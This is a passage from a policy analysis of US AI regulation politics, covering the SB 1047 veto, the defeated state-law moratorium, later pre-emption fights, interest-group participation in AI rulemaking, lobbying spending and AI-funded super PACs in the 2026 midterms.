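This does not prove that lobbying caused the veto. Newsom could have thought SB 1047 too heavy-handed without being lobbied, and he had just signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI harms, which fits his stated preference for rules about particular uses. The bill's faults were real but fixable, and Wiener had already amended it for Anthropic. The organised opposition probably explains why Newsom chose a veto over another round of amendments. He could veto the bill at little political risk because the public was quiet.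 Few voters were likely to hold it against him, even though the bill had majority support in every poll that presented both sides' arguments.

### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also backed it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the Senate effort. His committee's text tied the ban to $500 million of new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

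Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was the most important opponent. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws, including some that protect children. Critics argued that the exemptions would not work, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, called the deal a giveaway to technology companies, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The deal lasted about a day, and by Monday night Blackburn was sponsoring an amendment with Cantwell to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate voted at about 4:30 the next morning.

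The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates how strongly senators opposed it. The moratorium had lost nearly all its support before the vote, as StateScoop reported, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Trump wanted the bill on his desk by 4 July, and the Senate passed it 51–50 later on the day of the moratorium vote. With so few votes to spare, Republican leaders could not risk losing anyone over AI. Opponents only had to make the moratorium more trouble than it was worth, which did not require convincing 99 senators that states should regulate AI.

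### What the opponents stood to lose

Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. The attorneys general would have lost the power to enforce existing laws, including those against AI-generated robocalls and deepfakes. The governors would have lost authority over their own states and might have had to choose between an AI law and broadband funding. State legislators had nearly 100 AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending.

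Child-safety groups had been winning in state legislatures while Congress failed to pass an online safety law, so a ban on state action would have blocked nearly all progress for them. Musicians and other performers had a similar worry. Tennessee, the home of country music, had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to copy a performer's voice without permission. In her floor speech, quoted in Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, Blackburn said that it was the states that were protecting children and entertainers.

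Hardly any of these opponents were in Gail's position. An attorney general has a staff, a salary and direct access to senators, and defending the office's powers is part of the job. There are only about fifty attorneys general, so they are an intermediate group in Olson's terms, and taxpayers had already paid to organise them.

They were also not defending oversight of frontier developers, because almost none existed. When the Senate voted, no state required those companies to report safety incidents or undergo audits. In a statement that the Daily Caller News Foundation published, Blackburn said Congress could not block the states until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework, but she did not ask for anyone to monitor AI developers in return.

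The vote still mattered a great deal for monitoring, because Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later, and California could not have counted on enforcing it under the moratorium. State oversight laws seem to have survived as what Olson called a by-product, in this case of a fight over protections for children and performers and the powers of state governments.

### Pre-emption since the vote

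Supporters of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, soon tried again. In November 2025 Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

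The pressure had some effect anyway. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI, Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department. EPIC said the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

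Other states did not give in to industry opposition. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked him to veto it. In September a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate nude images of real people, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing, so the ruling does little to settle whether such laws are valid.

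The White House's next proposal, in March 2026, would have let states keep their general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection, as well as local control over where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). But states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The proposal came close to testing whether the coalition that had beaten the moratorium would also defend the states' power to monitor developers, since states would have lost that power while most of the coalition kept what it had been defending.

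The Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported that Blackburn called the proposal a roadmap and welcomed the administration to the discussion. But in June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a draft federal bill that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, while leaving states in charge of how people use it. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze to attack other state laws in court. That is a good reason to oppose the bill, but it is mainly a defence of state power, and the signatories were fewer than 3% of the country's state legislators.

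Someone who cared only about monitoring might well have supported that draft, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have sent licensed auditors into the largest developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, and fined companies up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Those audits would have been twice as frequent as SB 1047's, but the rules requiring them would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

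In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but spared laws that protect minors. The bill targeted only monitoring, which the 2025 moratorium had threatened a year earlier along with other state AI laws.

The industry's case for a single rulebook has some merit. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, cites states that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can use to do it. He also argues that conflicting rules fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is stronger for consumer products than for frontier monitoring, where the few companies affected can afford to file similar reports in several states. CCIA's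 estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much weaker. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and most of the money is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding the states. Trahan had proposed changing the FRONTIER Act's ban to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the change, according to Lau and colleagues. With Democrats about to control both houses, her version has better prospects than a freeze, though Trump could veto it.

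### How the predictions fared

The winners of both fights were trying to block a law, which is easier than passing one, as Leicht points out. The moratorium's defeat is therefore poor evidence that the same coalition could pass an audit law, and Newsom's veto is poor evidence that developers can get whatever they want.

SB 1047 fits the prediction that approval will far exceed action (number 1), although nobody measured how many people wrote or called. Both fights support the prediction that people mobilise against harms with identifiable victims (number 3), because Wiener's supporters had to ask people to imagine a future cyberattack, while Blackburn could talk about children and singers.

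The prediction about who does the organised work (number 2) fits the SB 1047 campaign well, but it fits the moratorium fight less well because it leaves out the state officials who did much to defeat the moratorium. Olson's logic explains their role, since they were few and each had a lot to lose. The mistake in the prediction was to treat government only as something that other groups put pressure on.

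The prediction that developers do best on quiet, technical questions (number 4) fits these cases less well. The moratorium was a clause deep inside a huge tax bill. Most voters weren't following it, but other officials were, and the companies lost without any great scandal to turn the public against them. SB 1047 got far more attention as a bill in its own right, and the developers won.

Neither campaign had incident or audit records from frontier developers, which bears on the prediction about records (number 5). The moratorium's opponents managed without them because they could point to existing laws and the people those laws protected. The supporters of SB 1047 had no such substitute. When Newsom asked for empirical evidence about the most powerful models, they could offer only forecasts and expert opinion.

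## Which organised groups take part in AI rulemaking

Unions, consumer bodies and professional associations already have members, staff and money. They could monitor AI developers without first overcoming free riding, because their members joined for other benefits, which Olson called selective incentives.

Some of these organisations can easily afford to lobby. AARP, which represents older Americans, spent $3.9 million on federal lobbying across all subjects in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Three years later, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on lobbying in a single quarter, for a combined $3.64 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). AARP and the record companies' association both lobbied on the AI issues that affected their own members. AARP's filing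 listed age discrimination by hiring software, and the association's listed the use of AI in creative works.

### Who answered the White House in 2025

American agencies invite comments on draft rules, and they also issue requests for information, which gather ideas and need not lead to a rule. In February 2025 the White House's science office issued one for the AI Action Plan, a statement of federal priorities. The office published 10,068 replies in April, and the White House (2025) said the number reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

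The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to sort the replies. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counted 9,313 from individuals, fewer than one American adult in 25,000. More than 90% of those were very short and hostile to AI, with no real policy proposal. About 95% concerned copyright, and many of those were about artists. Individuals wrote in when they thought AI companies were taking their work, and hardly any wrote about safety testing.

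IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 replies sent by organisations. About one in eight (605) concerned evidence of AI's risks, including testing by outside auditors and a system for reporting incidents. Nearly twice as many (1,129) concerned infrastructure such as power stations and chip factories. Advocacy organisations concentrated on ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property, while professional societies concentrated on standards, regulation and healthcare. Frontier developers as a group favoured infrastructure and deregulation and avoided the subject of risk evidence.

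Anthropic was an exception, arguing that developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks, according to *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a close reading of 45 of the replies. IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to compulsory outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted federal law to override state rules. Carvão and his colleagues conclude that industry and civil society want fundamentally different things, but their "civil society" category includes JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and every private individual, so their conclusion is weak evidence of what unions or consumer bodies want.

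Other governments heard from even fewer people. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three consultations, which drew 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia, where most came from academics. Only 17 nonprofit organisations replied to the American consultation, held in 2024, although it dealt with a central question for oversight: AI models whose weights anyone can download.

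Aaronson and Moreno put much of the blame on governments, which did little to advertise the consultations or to show that they had used the responses. This explanation differs from free riding and is probably partly right, but it doesn't explain why professional lobbyists, whose job includes following such notices, also stayed away.

### Evidence in public comments

Companies might dominate consultations by supplying technical information that nobody else has. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by counting the sources that commenters cited. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 AI-related federal consultations, run by ten agencies. Each consultation had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. They then dropped comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of which came from individuals. They also dropped form letters,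 such as a pair in which an animation artist and the owner of a small animation business objected in almost identical words to the copyright exemptions that OpenAI and Google wanted.

That left 2,664 comments. The researchers used a language model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. The table shows how many sources each kind of commenter cited, compared with a business comment of the same length.

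| Commenter | Citations relative to business |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 |
| Businesses | 1.00 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 |
| Universities | 2.40 |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did, and trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources. Organisations of all types commonly cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of these self-citations.

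Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with information, and note that companies cite little evidence while calling for "evidence-based" policy. But a count of citations can't show how useful the evidence was, and the study did not measure how the evidence affected regulators. For example, a university that cites dozens of papers on AI risk may not have seen the internal tests that a developer can describe without citing anything.

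Earlier research suggests that ordinary people have little reason to comment on proposed rules. Tran and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other work they review finds that mass campaigns have little measurable influence, while former environmental regulators said they valued data and technical recommendations. One person's form letter would therefore probably make no difference. A comment with good evidence has a better chance, but writing one takes staff time, and an organisation has to decide that AI oversight is worth it.

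### Lobbying outside the consultations

Companies also influence policy outside published comment processes. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose models. In 15 of 17 interviews, experts said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions officials discuss. Experts cited direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and company control of the information officials received in 9.

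Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, the danger Stigler's theory is best known for. Most interviewees also did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

Broad membership organisations stay out of AI rulemaking partly because they lack technical expertise. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more facts than anyone else. A British expert said this turns a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into a specialist one. A union already knows enough to argue about dismissals, but it would have to hire new people to argue about how well a developer tests its models.

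These impressions came from a small group recruited partly through personal contacts, and they predate the fight over SB 1047. Later research has added examples but has not settled how much influence companies have. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 ways in which industry can capture AI regulation and identified 249 instances in 100 news articles, but they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Political donations came up as an important channel in only four of the 2024 interviews, but the industry's election spending has grown a great deal since.

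*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on AI issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022 and about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. When each lobbyist is counted once per client, corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the total, and non-corporate clients such as unions, universities and advocacy groups for 18%. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91. The study counted anyone whose filings mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres, so most of these people may never have discussed the monitoring of developers.

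Anthropic spent $3.53 million on US lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Their totals for the first nine months were $5.64 million and $3.75 million. Older technology companies spend more. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Issue One (2026), which campaigns on money in politics, used filings to calculate that 11 large technology and AI companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million from January to June.

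Figures for AI safety groups are much smaller and less certain. Legis1, a lobbying tracker, puts Americans for Responsible Innovation's spending at $2.81 million, though this is not directly comparable with the companies' quarterly figures. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm that co-sponsored SB 1047, spent about $420,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* (2026). The site attributes that figure to Senate filings, but its automated check could not confirm it.

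Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying covered AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the company had asked the White House for a testing requirement the year before. Spending totals don't show what companies asked for, but they do show that those who could afford to take part were mostly companies.

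### Unions

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which forbids employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss someone. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition and argued that the bill's definitions were too broad, according to Mondaq (2026). Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026.

SB 947 protects workers whether or not they belong to a union, so non-members can free ride on it. But it covers something members already expect their union to handle. If Gail belonged to a union, she would want to know whether the scheduling program at her depot could get her fired, and her union's leaders could point to the law when they next asked for her vote. They would find it much harder to claim credit for an audit that prevented an accident at an AI company, because nobody would have seen the accident.

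Unions sometimes support developer oversight, as the Service Employees International Union in California did with SB 1047. But supporting a bill can require little more than a letter, while a sponsor usually helps to draft it and find the votes. Some unions also have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because their members build data centres.

### Consumer bodies and professional associations

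Consumer organisations work mainly on products that people already use, so they are well suited to handling complaints about chatbots or hiring software, but an unreleased model has no customers to complain. Public Citizen's lobbying study begins with Geoffrey Hinton's warning about human extinction and ends with five principles for Congress, including rules for each sector, more technical expertise for regulators, and protection for workers and children. More expertise would help officials monitor developers, but the principles do not include audits of frontier models or reports of their failures.

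Public Citizen sued over NHTSA's car-defect data, which concerned products that people already owned. The group might fight as hard for AI incident reports if they also concerned products that consumers had bought.

Professional associations tend to get involved in rules about their members' work. Dean Ball, a critic of AI regulation, wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI threatens the economic interests of people who work in law, healthcare, education, finance and many other white-collar services. He saw these groups as a problem for a central AI regulator, in addition to capture by AI companies. A medical association may therefore lobby hard over whether software should be allowed to diagnose patients, partly for safety and partly to protect doctors' incomes, but it gains nothing similar from a check on whether a developer's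 model weights are secure.

The US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, asked the White House for documentation that would let users and oversight bodies trace how an AI system reached its results. The association's members have the skills to carry out audits and might earn money from them, so it has more reason than most groups to want an audit law.

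### Insurers and business customers

An insurer can profit from safer clients because it pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes cases in which insurers audited clients, funded safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. In other cases, insurers underpriced their policies to win business or helped clients avoid liability through superficial compliance. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

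Suppose an insurer covers a developer for losses of up to $500 million, and a new audit law would cut the yearly chance of a loss that large from 2% to 1%. The insurer would expect to save 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year, until competition forced it to lower its premiums, so it could sensibly spend $1 million lobbying for the law. If 20 insurers shared the cover equally, each would save only $250,000 a year and would prefer that another insurer paid for the lobbying. Insurers whose policies exclude catastrophes, as most do, would save nothing from the law.

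Trout concludes that insurers could do a lot to make frontier AI safer, but probably won't without government intervention. He suggests requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover in a way that encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. In the example, that insurer would keep the whole $5 million saving. But it would be a doubtful advocate of stricter laws, because the companies it was supposed to check would own it.

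Business customers have a good reason to want oversight of developers. If the law regulates only how people use AI, hospitals, banks and shops have to comply instead of developers. One of Wei's interviewees in Europe warned of requirements moving from the companies that build general-purpose models to those that deploy them.

Business customers, however, also want new products quickly and cheaply, and many belong to trade associations that also represent technology companies. Two of Wei's interviewees thought that large corporations may have more control over these associations' decisions. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 1047, which would have regulated developers, and SB 947, which regulates employers. It evidently preferred less regulation of both groups to shifting duties from its ordinary members to the companies that train the models. A large customer can also sometimes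 get what it needs by contract, for example by asking a developer for test results on the product it is buying.

### Specialist safety groups

The groups that work directly on developer oversight have staff who understand the subject and patrons who want them to work on it, but few members who could vote or strike. Legis1 reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation had hired another lobbying firm and two people new to federal lobbying, so specialist lobbying is growing. A legislator may find these groups' advice excellent and still know that ignoring it will lose few votes.

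AI safety groups also lobby on the same subject as a company they want to oversee. Anthropic spent about 13 times as much on lobbying in nine months of 2026 as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did in all of 2025. Anthropic lobbies on many issues besides safety, but when it argues for testing rules, it is probably one of their best-funded supporters. The rules it supports may well be good, but legislators still need someone independent to tell them where those rules are too weak, and the organisations with the most members have mostly chosen other work.

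### Whether their own causes are more urgent

These organisations could reply that they have chosen the right issues. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil-rights groups, told the White House that AI had already contributed to wrongful arrests, refused loans, worse healthcare and barriers to housing, and asked for legally enforceable bias audits. Carvão and colleagues note that groups like this have limited funding. If one moved a lawyer from wrongful arrests to frontier-model security, it would give up helping identifiable people to make a small change in a risk that experts dispute.

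This is a strong defence of any single group's decision to stay out. An organisation also has obligations to the people who fund it, and AARP's members did not join to have their dues spent on overseeing AI laboratories. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a group has weighed the risks and put its own cause first or is leaving the work to others, because in both cases it stays away from the consultation.

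The reply is weaker when applied to all the groups together. If each puts its own members first, hardly anyone works on a risk that is spread across all of them. Where only 17 nonprofits have commented, an 18th with something new to say could add more than it would in a debate with many participants. If the risk is as serious as some developers' own employees believe, it would also harm the people these groups represent.

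The choice is also less stark because some of the unions' causes depend on developers' records. SB 947 limits what an employer may do with software, but a worker who challenges a decision may also need a developer's incident reports to show that the model has made the same mistake elsewhere. Unions would have a much better reason to campaign for access to those reports if they expected the reports to cover their own members' workplaces.

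## Campaign money in the 2026 US midterms

People who work for AI companies or invest in them also tried to influence who would write the laws by funding two rival networks of super PACs in the 2026 midterms. One network sought lighter regulation of developers and the other closer oversight. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

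### The two networks

The political network Leading the Future started in August 2025 and supports a single set of federal AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), part of a tracker of election filings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. In October 2026 it added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres.

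Public First followed some months later, led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function" for Public First's creation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Public First also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. A related nonprofit, Public First Action, campaigns on policy and does not have to name its donors. It wants developers to disclose more about their models, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards.

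### What each network spent

Bloomberg reported after the election, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. These figures suggest that the pro-oversight side spent more, but Federal Election Commission filings suggest that it spent less, at least on particular candidates.

The filings list independent expenditures, such as advertisements and mailings for or against a named candidate. The writer Molly White totals them in her tracker (Citation Needed's *Networks* and *Leading the Future*). The latest figure for Public First is the sum of the totals in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* summarises CNBC's count, which includes other groups that want stronger safeguards.

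| Source | Date (2026) | What it counts | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed | July | Independent expenditures | $24.7m | $20.8m |
| UA.News, from CNBC | 20 October | Spending on candidates | $34m | $39m, with allied groups |
| Citation Needed and Transformer | Late November to 1 December | Independent expenditures | $37.3m | $26.4m |
| NDTV Profit, from Bloomberg | After the election | Total spending | At least $54m | More than $63m |

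Overheads probably explain most of the gap for Leading the Future. Its super PACs had raised about $76 million from outside donors and finished with just over $20 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). About $55 million had therefore left their accounts, close to Bloomberg's figure. Leading the Future had advertised a total of $125 million for the second half of 2025 alone, but that included affiliated nonprofits (NOTUS, 2026).

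Public First's $63 million figure is harder to check because Bloomberg got it from the group. The filings account for $26.4 million, and the network also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress. Public First Action may have spent much of the remaining $34 million or so on issue advertising and other policy work, which these totals exclude. Based on the filings alone, Leading the Future spent about 40% more than Public First on supporting and opposing candidates.

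### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Jerry Nadler was retiring, and the seat was so heavily Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a New York law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report incidents.

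Think Big's first reported spending against Bores was $118,350 on 10 December 2025, according to Transformer's *All Activity*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Think Big had spent $1.1 million by the time Public First's Democratic arm joined the race with $450,000 in February. Public First had still spent less than $500,000 for Bores by the end of March. It then spent more than $14 million in the twelve weeks before the vote, for a total of $15.03 million. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) puts the final sum against Bores at $8.16 million.

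Think Big's messages focused on immigration. It accused Bores of hypocrisy for criticising Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) when he had worked for Palantir, a data company with ICE contracts. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, had co-founded Palantir and supported the immigration crackdown.

On 23 June Bores lost by 35% to 39% to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. It is hard to credit Leading the Future with much of Lasher's win, because Public First had spent nearly twice as much for Bores as Think Big had spent against him. Lasher also had the support of Nadler, the governor and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher's campaign, according to HR NEWS (2026). The $8 million of attacks could have decided a four-point race,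 but so could any of Lasher's other advantages.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not send an opponent of regulation to Congress either. Leading the Future may have cared more about warning other legislators. Doug Calidas of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in February that members of both parties feared a repeat of 2024, when the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, helped defeat several of its critics. Election results will not show whether a legislator dropped an audit bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was.

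The attack also hurt Leading the Future in other ways. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days around the primary, which its organisers attributed to a backlash, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million, about three times what the network had spent against Bores. He wrote to staff that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again.

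### Advertisements about something else

Leading the Future planned from the start to campaign on whatever would appeal to voters, even if its advertisements never mentioned AI. In Texas, for example, its advertisements called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. The group borrowed this method from Fairshake, with which it shares a strategist, Josh Vlasto.

Both sides used AI money to pay for advertisements about other subjects. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican supported by Public First, that repeated President Trump's praise of her. Another, for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat supported by Think Big, said she stood up to drug companies.

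The television advertisements were about subjects other than AI. This is a sensible way to elect someone, because a voter who cares most about prices will respond to a message about prices, but it does little to create demand for oversight. Advertisements about AI could have given people some of Downs's "free" information on the subject. The candidates knew who had helped them and why, so the money could influence legislators without making AI more salient to voters. That suits a developer that prefers quiet politics much better than it suits a campaign for public oversight.

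Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, and barred the group from using either gift to influence a candidate's election. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the donation one way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". The money for public education may have raised public demand for oversight more than the candidate advertisements did, though nobody has published a measurement of its effect.

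### The retreat before November

Both networks spent most of their money in the primaries, a total of $50.7 million, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). By then, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Less than a third of Leading the Future's general-election spending was in competitive races, and it still had $34 million in the bank.

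Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and the spread of AI. Leading the Future's explanation, in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, is that money has more effect in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and shape the candidate's views on AI policy. Both explanations are plausible. In a safe seat the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, so a group that wants allies there has good reason to spend early. But that doesn't explain why Leading the Future left $20 million unspent in a year when many general-election races were close.

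Public First might have retreated because it was short of money. At the end of September its two party arms had about $1.3 million left between them, and any further spending depended on new transfers from Public First Action or its donors. Unpopularity cannot explain the retreat, since voters broadly agreed with Public First's cause.

In its largest general-election effort, Leading the Future backed Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. It spent about $5.2 million on her over the whole campaign, but she lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Democrats were winning in unexpected places that night, so Graham might have lost even without AI money. Still, her defeat shows that a few million dollars could not protect a candidate from a national swing.

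### Why the win rates mislead

Members of Congress will have seen win rates that make the groups look more successful. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 (85%) had won when Bloomberg published its count, with two races undecided. Of the 17 candidates Public First backed, 10 (59%) won.

A group can get a high success rate by backing people who would have won anyway. Suppose 40 of the 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning before any spending, and the other eight had a 40% chance. The group would then expect about 41 winners (38 plus 3.2) even if its spending changed no votes. These chances are invented, but many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that the Senate candidates the group supported in Louisiana and Oklahoma were already front-runners with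 Trump's endorsement.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this the "back the winners" strategy and thinks it serves two purposes, improving the win rate and buying or rewarding loyalty. The side that crypto and AI super PACs supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided when she wrote. Most of the money in those races came from crypto, so the results are stronger evidence of weakness in the crypto model, which the AI networks had copied, than of how the AI networks themselves performed.

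The rates also leave out the campaign against Bores, Leading the Future's largest single expense, because they count only the candidates each network backed. Transformer's *OK Senate* shows that both networks supported Kevin Hern for the Senate in Oklahoma, so his victory would count as a success for both stricter oversight and lighter regulation.

Winners may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Public First may get more from each winner, because two of its ten, Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had already written important AI bills as state legislators. But Public First needs enough votes to pass a law, whereas Leading the Future only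 has to help stop one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### Who paid for the pro-oversight campaign

Public First's two party arms had raised about $29 million by the end of September. Around $23 million of it came from Public First Action, so the filings don't show who originally gave it. Most of the named donors are wealthy people in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and five other Anthropic employees gave a total of more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Carson said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also contributed.

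Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that by the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations directly to candidates, worth more than $880,000 in total. The average was over $12,500 per donor, which implies roughly 70 donors. They look much more like Marwell and Oliver's critical mass, a few people with money who care a great deal, than like a mass movement.

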